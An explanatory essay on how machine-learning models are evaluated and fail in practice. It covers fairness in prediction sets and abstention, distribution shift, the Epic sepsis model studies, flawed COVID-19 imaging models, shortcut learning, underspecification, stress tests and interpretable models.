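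A tester can guarantee coverage for each of a few large groups by calibrating separately for each one, given enough labelled cases from each group and a record of who belongs to which. Equal coverage may still not lead to fair decisions. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested how people made decisions with the help of prediction sets. Sets with equal coverage across groups produced larger disparities between groups than sets with coverage guaranteed only on average. Cresswell and colleagues recommend making the sets similar in size across groups instead.

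### Letting the model abstain

A hospital can also use only the model's confident answers and send the other cases to a doctor. Suppose a calibrated model is 95% confident about 800 scans and 70% confident about another 200. If it answers all 1,000, it makes about 100 errors, or 10%. If it abstains on the 200 doubtful scans and doctors read them instead, it makes about 40 errors on the other 800, or 5%. Raising the confidence threshold further reduces the model's errors but gives doctors more scans to read.

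When a model's confidence scores are used to choose which items go to human reviewers, the order of the scores matters more than their accuracy. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that, in tests of language models used as content moderators, temperature scaling reduced expected calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It left the order of the items unchanged, so human reviewers would have received the same items as before.

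Abstention can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy for some groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested abstention on five datasets of images and text. Average accuracy rose on all five. When the task was to judge how two sentences relate, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. But when the task was to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the model abstained more.

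Letting a model abstain when it is unsure can lower its accuracy on a group if it is wrong about most of that group's members. Its least confident answers are right about half the time, so dropping them can leave a higher proportion of mistakes among the confident answers that remain. Jones and colleagues proved a version of this for confidence distributions with a certain symmetrical shape. They also found that abstention helped every group when they first trained the model to be about equally accurate on all of them, which requires knowing the groups during training.

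Changing how the model measures confidence has given mixed results. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested three general-purpose image models as classifiers, with thresholds meant to let them answer about 80% of cases. They measured confidence either by the margin, which is the gap between the two highest logits, or by the highest logit alone. On photographs of birds against land or water, the margin left the least-answered group 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall answer rate. Switching to the highest logit narrowed that gap to 4 to 6 points but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points. On a second dataset, of objects in six kinds of surroundings, the same switch raised the error rate in the worst surroundings by 5 to 7 points.

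Models can abstain at similar rates for different groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) describes models of schoolchildren's learning that abstained on about 20% of cases, with rates between 19% and 22% for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender. The rate did rise with age, from 15–18% in the younger year groups to 22–29% in the older ones.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) analyses an arrangement in which a human decision-maker judges a case without seeing a prediction whenever the model abstains. If the model abstains more often for one group, people decide more of that group's cases unaided. Whether the group's members are better or worse off depends on how accurate those unaided decisions are.

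## Performance in new places and populations

When a hospital installs a sepsis model, the model has usually been built on data from other hospitals' patients. Any difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift. How much harm a shift does, and whether it can be corrected without collecting new outcome data, depends on what has changed.

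### Three kinds of shift

A population of patients has a joint distribution, P(X, Y), which gives the probability of every combination of inputs X and outcome Y. It factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X) = P(Y) P(X | Y)

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. An example is a move to a hospital with older patients, provided that patients with identical records have the same risk at both hospitals. Suppose a model misdiagnoses 5% of patients under 65 and 15% of those 65 or older. Its error rate is 7% at the first hospital, where 20% of patients are 65 or older, and 10% at the second, where half are. A tester can calculate the second rate without any diagnoses from the second hospital by reweighting the first hospital's test cases, so that each older patient counts 2.5 times (50% divided by 20%) and each younger one 0.625 times (50% divided by 80%). A developer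 can retrain the model with the same weights. Reweighting reduces precision, so 2,000 cases weighted this way give about as precise an estimate as 1,280 ordinary ones. If the first hospital treated no children, reweighting its records cannot show how the model performs on them.

Under label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same. In a bad flu season, more of the people who come for a chest X-ray have pneumonia, but pneumonia still looks the same on the image. Suppose a model flags 60% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without. If b is the new base rate, the model will flag a share 0.6b + 0.1(1 − b) of all patients. A hospital that sees it flag 15% can solve for b and get 10%, again without confirming any diagnoses. It can then correct each patient's probability by multiplying the odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. If the base rate used to be 5% and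 the model was calibrated then, a patient with a stated risk of 20% now has a risk of about 35%.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X), so that the same record implies a different risk. A new strain of a virus with different symptoms can cause it, as can a new definition of the disease. For example, a change in the definition of sepsis more than halved the number of cases Dutta and colleagues counted among the same patients. Detecting and correcting for concept shift both require new labels, because the inputs may look exactly as they did before.

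The corrections for label shift and covariate shift each assume that only that kind of shift has occurred, which researchers can't confirm with unlabelled data. If a hospital sees more feverish patients than there were in the training data, the cause may be more infections (label shift) or a heatwave (covariate shift), and the two call for different adjustments. Moving a model between hospitals usually changes several things at once.

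### Testing at another site

External validation tests a finished model at a site, or on a population, that was not used to build it, by collecting outcomes there and measuring the model's errors. A random held-out test instead splits one pool of records, so the training and test cases share the same scanners, laboratory routines and billing habits. A model that has learned to recognise one hospital's equipment will pass such a test, even though that knowledge is useless or harmful at another hospital.

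External validation measures the combined effect of all the differences between two sites. It doesn't show how much each difference contributes, so the best-known case in medicine was harder to interpret than the headlines suggested.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. The company had built it using a form of logistic regression on data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by 2021, when University of Michigan researchers published what they described as its first independent validation. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* covers that study.

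The Michigan team reviewed 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold of 6, it flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, of which 843 involved sepsis, for a true positive rate of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases. In 660 of the 843 cases it caught, the patient received timely antibiotics anyway, so an alert might have made a difference in only the other 183.

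Staff who responded only to each patient's first alert would have had to evaluate about eight people to find one with sepsis. If they had responded to every alert to find sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would have needed 109 evaluations per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to catch as many possible cases as it can, and had skipped the tuning that should come before real use. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. Epic is right about the 183 patients, and a hospital might accept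 many false alarms to find them. The complaint about the threshold is weaker, because Michigan Medicine used a threshold of 6 for its own alerts and Epic recommended a value between 5 and 8. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would have missed at least as many cases. The AUC of 0.63 doesn't depend on the threshold.

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, gave a better defence of Epic in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a news item from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI). He said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh said the company had built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time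 they recognised it. Michigan used clinical criteria closer to those of the federal health agencies, so its study tested the model both at a new hospital and against a new definition of sepsis.

Later work at Michigan suggests how much the timing matters. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, scored the same model on 77,582 hospitalisations at the university's hospital in three ways, each time taking the highest score that a patient had reached by a given moment:

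| Scores counted | AUC | True positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The hospital and the definition of sepsis are the same in every row, but the AUC ranges from excellent to slightly worse than chance. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria, and the model could use such orders as inputs. Much of its apparent ability to predict sepsis came from the actions of doctors who already suspected it. Some of the fall in AUC may instead be due to having less data on a patient early in a stay.

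The change of hospital therefore can't explain all of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's 0.63, and may not explain even most of it. Dutta and colleagues cite a study done elsewhere that identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range, for the same version.

The Epic sepsis model's performance still varied between hospitals. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (University of Michigan IHPI) describes a comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 encounters between them. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other conditions. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a true positive rate of only 14.7% within a six-hour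 window in two county emergency departments in Texas.

### The second version

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It replaces the logistic regression with an ensemble of decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems that had each tuned it locally. They set the threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60% of cases.

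| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate among encounters tested | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 1, running in the background, had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84, and version 2 performed better at every site. Both versions were tested on the same patients with the same definition of sepsis, so this is much stronger evidence of improvement than any comparison across studies.

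A hospital can't reuse another's alert threshold. To catch 60% of their sepsis cases, Emory needed a threshold of 37 and Michigan had to go down to 14, where nearly seven in eight alerts were false. Michigan also had to leave out 30% of its sepsis cases because those patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, when Epic considers the scores unreliable.

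Some of the variation in AUC comes from the mix of patients rather than from how well the model handles any one of them. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the encounters in the test by Dutta and colleagues were emergency visits that ended without admission. Few of those people had sepsis, and most were presumably easy to rank below someone who did. The AUC was 0.89 over all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. A hospital that sees many mildly ill people will tend to report a higher AUC than a referral centre running the same software. Because of this covariate shift, the AUCs of 0.82 at Michigan and 0.92 at MetroHealth don't show which hospital uses the model better.

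Local tuning also makes it less clear what counts as external validation. Once a hospital has retrained the model on its own records, testing it on later patients there is closer to a held-out test than to a test in a new place. Dutta and colleagues suggest this may be why their result matched Epic's own figures for version 2. Wong and colleagues say they can't judge how the model would perform without tuning.

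Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the untuned version on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals near Boston. Its AUC was 0.86, well within the range for the tuned versions. That might mean that tuning adds little, or that Tufts has patients whose sepsis is easier to predict. Researchers would need to run both versions on the same patients to find out.

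Tuttle and colleagues examined how such numbers are calculated. The usual method gives each patient one score, the highest before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. Most patients without sepsis left within a few hours, which gave the model little time to raise a false alarm about them. For patients with sepsis, the Tufts calculation used only the last eight hours before onset and ignored any earlier alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues tested, hour by hour, whether a patient's recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. The positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. Silencing a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do to spare their staff, reduced the AUC to 0.53, because early false alarms suppressed later, better-timed alerts.

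By Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still running version 1, the weaker model, in August 2025. Evidence that either version saves lives is thin. Dutta and colleagues found one study, which reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced version 1 alerts. But the study compared patients before and after the change and identified them by billing codes. Greater awareness of sepsis could have added milder cases to the later group and made its death rate look better.

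### The COVID-19 models

In 2020, when COVID-19 was only months old, researchers built models to diagnose it or predict its course from chest X-rays or CT scans. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020) reviewed these models. A search up to early October of that year found 2,212 studies, of which 415 passed a first screening and 61 passed a further quality check. The reviewers judged none of the 61 to be of potential clinical use, citing flawed methods, underlying biases or both.

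Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) conducted a broader review, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, which included models of any kind. An early version covered 145 models. According to *Predicting COVID-19 mortality with electronic medical records*, the reviewers called all 50 models that predicted how severe a case would become "poorly reported, highly biased, and overly optimistic."

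One of the 50 scored CT scans using a system previously used to predict deaths from avian influenza. Its AUC was 0.90 on 27 patients, with a reported 95% confidence interval of 0.87 to 0.93. The standard formula gives a margin of more than 0.1 either way for so few patients, so the reported interval is hard to believe.

The Michigan researchers ran Epic's model on new patients and counted its mistakes, whereas the COVID-19 reviewers read papers and found that the reported tests couldn't support the claims. Some of the COVID-19 models might have worked, but hospitals couldn't have told which ones.

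### Five measures of reliability

External validation takes time and labelled cases, so developers would like to know whether a model that does well on tests they can run in advance will also do well elsewhere. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, looked for such a relationship in more than 500 image classifiers, some of which they trained themselves and some of which came from earlier research. The classifiers performed three real tasks, each with a shift built in:

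- Naming the animal in a photograph from an automatic wildlife camera (182 species labels), with test images from cameras that supplied no training images.
- Identifying land use in satellite images (62 categories), with training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onwards.
- Detecting breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes, from microscope images. Three hospitals supplied the training data, and two others supplied one test set each.

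Corso and colleagues gave each model five scores, each normally between 0 and 1. Accuracy was the share of correct answers on held-out data like the training data. Robustness to shift was accuracy on shifted data divided by accuracy on unshifted data, averaged over two real shifts and one artificial corruption of the images. Adversarial robustness was the same ratio for images that an attacker had subtly altered to cause mistakes. The calibration score was 1 minus twice the expected calibration error, averaged over unshifted and shifted data. The last score was an AUC for telling the task's own images from unrelated ones, such as a satellite photograph given to the cancer model.

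The five scores were largely independent of one another, with a few exceptions that seemed specific to one dataset. A developer who improves a model's calibration, for instance, has no reason to expect it to perform better at a new hospital. A few techniques raised several scores together, including using more training data, combining several models, and starting from a large model already trained on other images.

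Corso and colleagues also averaged the five scores into a single "holistic reliability" score, while conceding that the average loses detail and that the weights should depend on the application. Two hypothetical models show how much it can hide:

| | Accuracy | Robustness to shift | Adversarial robustness | Calibration | Spotting foreign inputs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
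| Model E | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Model D would suit a radiology department better, since few people there have a motive to tamper with the images. It would be a very poor choice for a website that filters banned pictures, where users constantly try to get past the filter. The average is a poor guide because the five scores are independent. If they rose and fell together, such pairs of models would be rare and averaging would do little harm. In a summary of the work for CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University that funded it, the team argued that it would be a mistake for regulators to write a single specification or test for reliability.

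Across many models and datasets, accuracy before a shift predicts accuracy after it, often along a nearly straight line, as it did when Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test. Corso and colleagues saw the same trend in the wildlife and satellite tasks. This is compatible with their robustness scores being independent of accuracy, because they defined robustness as accuracy after a shift divided by ordinary accuracy, which removes the straight-line relationship. Suppose three models are 60%, 70% and 80% accurate on ordinary data and 48%, 56% and 64% accurate after a shift. The two sets of accuracies are perfectly correlated, but every model has a robustness score of 0.8, so a model's accuracy doesn't help predict its robustness score. This definition also gives a perfect robustness score to a model that is 50% accurate everywhere.

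The straight-line relationship helps in choosing among models, because the one that performs best on ordinary data will probably also perform best after the shift. A hospital can't use it to predict how much performance will drop until someone has measured other models on the same shifted data.

The line also did not appear in the medical task, which used cancer images. Accuracy at the new hospitals varied widely and ordinary accuracy predicted it poorly, as earlier research on the same data had found. Across the three tasks, a model's accuracy under one shift was less closely related to its accuracy under another than to its ordinary accuracy. A good result at one outside hospital is therefore limited evidence of how the model will perform at another.

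## Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can pass a held-out test, and even a test at another hospital, by relying on something that has little to do with its task. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin cancer model that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the moles they thought were cancerous, so ink in a photograph was a good sign of cancer, but it's no help with a mole that no doctor has examined.

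Ink is an example of a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the target in the training data but isn't what the model is meant to learn. A model that ignored the ink would do worse on held-out photographs from the same clinics, and collecting more photographs from those clinics wouldn't change that.

Underspecification means that one training procedure can produce many models with equal test scores but different behaviour in use. Suppose every malignant mole in the training photographs has a ragged edge, which is a real medical sign, and also looks dark because of the lighting in one clinic. No benign mole has either feature. A model that uses the edge and a model that uses the darkness get the same score, so the data don't favour either one, and which one the developer gets depends on chance events during training.

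D'Amour and colleagues suggest telling the two problems apart by training the model again. If relying on the wrong pattern improves accuracy on the data, every copy should have the same defect, but if it makes no difference to accuracy, the defect will vary from copy to copy. Removing a shortcut usually lowers accuracy on the original test, whereas the second problem can be addressed without losing accuracy, by choosing the better of two equally accurate models.

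### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a US research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate program that produced readable if-then rules learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

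Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but in the hospital records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients. Hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment was effective enough to lower their death rate below that of the others. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. Suppose that 25% of asthmatic patients would die if sent home and 6% die in intensive care, while the average for all patients is 11%. The records show only the 6%, so a model trained on them rates asthmatic patients as safer than average and recommends sending them home. The model predicts the risk of death under the usual treatment, but the hospital needs to know the risk if the patient is sent home.

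A held-out test can't expose this error, because the test patients received the same intensive care as the training patients.

The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew several ways to remove it, such as leaving asthma out of the inputs. They were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but a researcher could see the weight it gave asthma and change it by hand.

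### Hospital markers in X-rays

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and kept X-rays from Indiana for external tests. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of those from the NIH. A network also correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the test images from each of these two institutions.

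A model that recognises the hospital can score well on a test that pools the two sources. Zech and colleagues ranked the pooled images by hospital alone and got an AUC of 0.861. AUC compares each positive case with each negative one, and in nearly three-quarters of those pairs the positive case came from Mount Sinai and the negative one from the NIH. A network trained on both sources reached 0.931 on the pooled test, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images.

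To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused this, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of cases from each source varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
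| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The balanced set gave the worst internal result and the best external one. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the 3,807 Indiana images showed pneumonia. However, the internal gains from imbalance are too large to be due to chance.

Training and testing at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished inpatient X-rays from emergency department X-rays without error in 6,254 images, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

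Training rewarded shortcuts even more strongly in many of the COVID-19 models built in 2020. Their developers took images of infected patients from one collection and images of uninfected patients from another, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach with 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Their models lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*, the team audited hundreds of slightly different models because randomness in training can produce a range of them.

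DeGrave and colleagues then edited the images. X-rays carry small markers that show the patient's left or right side, and their style differed between the collections. Pasting in a marker typical of the positive collection raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 by more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top edge of the picture, to match the positioning in the positive images, also raised the odds by more than the random swaps did.

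External validation can't catch shortcuts that also work at the outside hospital. The difference in positioning appeared in the Spanish data too, so part of the remaining performance there may still have had nothing to do with disease. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A model that detects the tube would score well at every hospital that treats the condition this way, but would miss untreated patients who have just arrived in the emergency department.

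Researchers have since tried to find shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each look for one specific difference between positive and negative images. The diagnosis could be predicted from sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. A negative result rules out only the differences that the networks were built to detect. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) presents software that checks large X-ray collections and picks out images for people to review. The paper calls shortcut learning a major reason why the pandemic produced no clinically viable X-ray or CT models, and warns that adding more data does not necessarily help.

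### The tank detector

The best-known story about a model learning a shortcut is probably false. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network passed a test on held-out photographs but failed on new ones, because the tanks had been photographed on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay that collects dozens of retellings, found no original source. In some versions the tanks were photographed on sunny days, and in others the network detects the time of day or how a laboratory developed the film. In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and colleagues at Philco-Ford did build a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, and the team's image processing removed differences in overall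 brightness. The essay traces the legend to a conference at which the computer scientist Edward Fredkin raised the reasonable question of whether such a network might only be detecting brightness, but his question isn't evidence that the network failed.

The essay also shows how such stories start. In 2016, researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the picture, to see whether people would spot the fault. A year later, a writer described it as a network that had gone wrong by accident.

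### Many models, one score

D'Amour and colleagues define underspecification using a set of models. Let F be all the functions that a training procedure could return, and let R(f) be the expected loss of function f on new cases from the population that supplied the training data. The equally good models are those whose loss is within some small margin ε of the lowest possible:

F* = { f in F : R(f) ≤ lowest R + ε }

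A held-out test estimates a model's expected error on the population the test data came from. It can show that a model's error is close to the lowest achievable, but it can't distinguish between the models that meet this standard. The training procedure is underspecified if many models meet it. This is harmful when those models behave differently on cases from outside the original population.

One of the paper's examples is a simple model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects β others per day at the start and stays infectious for D days, so early cases grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D. Data from the first weeks determine only this rate. If it is 0.2, β could be 0.3 with D at 10 days, or 0.7 with D at 2 days. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at once at the peak, and the second predicts less than 5%.

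Nobody can list the members of F* for a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled some. They trained many copies of a network with the same data, design and settings, changing only the random seed, which determines chance elements of training such as the network's starting values. After confirming that the copies scored nearly equally on ordinary held-out data, they gave each copy a harder test. They checked whether the results varied more than the ordinary scores, whether the ordinary scores predicted them, and whether the copies differed systematically rather than by luck.

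The image recognition experiment used 50 trained copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, and 30 of BiT, a larger network first trained on a much bigger image collection. The harder tests used digitally altered ImageNet pictures and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy across copies, with the standard deviation in brackets.

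| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary images. On pixelated images, the range within two standard deviations of their average accuracy was about 15% to 25%. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not predict its accuracy on the altered ones. Recht and colleagues found a straight-line relationship between old and new ImageNet scores, but they compared models whose accuracy ranged from 35% to 83%. The copies' ordinary accuracy differed by only a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little variation to be a useful predictor.

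The medical case study used a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, based on the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions (five seeds for each of three network designs), and all scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a 100-point measure of precision and recall. Kidney injury was about equally common at all hours, but the timing of blood tests was informative because most patients have a routine test in the morning, and doctors order extra ones at other times for patients they are watching closely.

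To test models that predict kidney injury, researchers shifted the recorded times of day in patients' records and deleted blood tests that weren't directly relevant to kidney injury. The models' scores fell and spread further apart. Of two versions that differed only in their random seed, one was far more sensitive to the changes, and most of the decisions that flipped were at different points in the records for each version. When the researchers retrained a model without the time of day, its score on the ordinary test stayed the same, so the models had been able to use that information but hadn't needed it.

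These models date from 2020. D'Amour and colleagues think their experiments understate the problem, because the seed is only one of many arbitrary choices in training.

### Who gets which answer

Equally accurate models can also give different answers about the same person, even in ordinary cases, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. At least one of the two answers must be wrong, so the share of cases on which two models differ can't exceed the sum of their error rates. The loan model described earlier was wrong about 28% of applicants, so another model with the same accuracy could differ from it on up to 56%, or 1,120 of the 2,000.

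Actual disagreement is usually well below this limit, because some cases are hard for every model. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies could have disagreed on up to 48% of ordinary ImageNet pictures but disagreed on 16%. Pairs of BiT copies disagreed on 6.4%. On ObjectNet, the rates rose to 51% for ResNet-50 and 25% for BiT.

Two models with the same error rate may be equally profitable for a lender. If one would accept an applicant whom the other would refuse, the decision depends on a random seed, and the lender can't use the held-out score to choose between them. Averaging the predictions of many copies trained with different seeds makes the result depend less on any one seed. But D'Amour and colleagues warn that the average includes copies that behave badly in new conditions, so it may do worse there than one carefully chosen copy.

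### Three kinds of stress test

Choosing carefully among equally good models requires a test that some of them fail. A stress test goes beyond average accuracy by using inputs chosen to check one required behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds.

A stratified test divides the ordinary test set into groups and measures performance in each. One team did this for ten copies of a model that identifies skin conditions, grouping about 4,000 cases by skin type on a six-point scale. Accuracy varied more between copies within some skin types than it did overall, so a developer could have drawn different conclusions about the model's fairness depending on which copy they tested. The evidence is modest, because chance could easily explain the extra variation in three of the four skin types that the team analysed. Only type IV, with 798 cases, suggested a systematic difference.

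In a shifted test, the whole test set differs from the training data in some specific way, as with the pixelated photographs. In another example, the team took ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease from images of the retina and tested them on images from a type of camera not used for the training data. The AUC varied more between copies than on the standard test, and two copies whose probabilities were about equally well calibrated on the four familiar cameras were calibrated quite differently on the new one. A clinic that bought a new camera could not have predicted this from the original test results.

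In a contrastive test, the tester changes one thing about a single input and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't, or stays the same when it should change. D'Amour and colleagues used the language model BERT to build 100 models that score how similar two sentences are. They compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and then with "a man is walking". Since nothing in the first sentence indicates the doctor's sex, the two scores should be equal. The team repeated this for many professions and measured how strongly the gap between the scores correlated with the share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 among models of similar accuracy. Testers often don't need labels, because they are comparing a model's outputs with each other. DeGrave and colleagues also ran a contrastive test when they swapped X-ray markers.

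Passing one stress test is little evidence that a model will pass another. The team also trained 100 models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and all had an accuracy between 83.4% and 84.4% on a standard test. The team then ran stress tests involving spelling mistakes, negation, numbers and other difficulties, and results on different tests were mostly only weakly related. Developers therefore need a separate test for each behaviour they care about, and they need to repeat the tests after retraining, since a result applies to one trained model and not to the method that produced it. A hospital that retrains its sepsis model on local records, for example, has a new model to test, even if the software has the same name.

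### Does trust require seeing inside?

A stress test checks only for problems that someone has thought of. In the pneumonia project, nobody would have thought to test whether asthma lowered the predicted risk, which is why Caruana and colleagues argue for models that people can read.

Their method builds a risk score by addition:

log-odds of death = baseline + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve showing how one input, such as age, changes the score, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of inputs. A doctor can look at every curve and heat map. A total score of −2.2 means a 10% risk of death. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which would raise that risk to at least 23%.

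On data from 14,199 pneumonia patients, this model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees and are hard to interpret. It learned the asthma pattern again, and also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk, two patterns the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. An expert can redraw any of the model's curves. Correcting the asthma curve might lower the model's score on the old records, because asthma is associated with survival in that data, so the decision to correct it has to be based on medical knowledge.

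Readable curves have limits. Caruana and colleagues caution that the curves show correlations, and that adding or removing one input can change the curves for the others. Their second model, which predicts readmission to hospital, has more than 4,000 terms, too many to check one by one. Such curves also suit named quantities such as age or temperature much better than the pixels of an X-ray, and the X-ray network that Zech and colleagues used has almost seven million adjustable numbers.

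Developers of image models often use explanation maps, which colour the parts of a picture that most affected the output. Experiments on shortcuts give reasons to doubt that doctors can rely on these maps. DeGrave and colleagues' maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, which would have reassured a doctor, although the models owed most of their performance to shortcuts. *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Diagnostic Technologies*, a review from October 2025, however, credits COVID-19 imaging systems with "excellent interpretability" because such maps highlight the diseased areas, and says this gives doctors reliable support.

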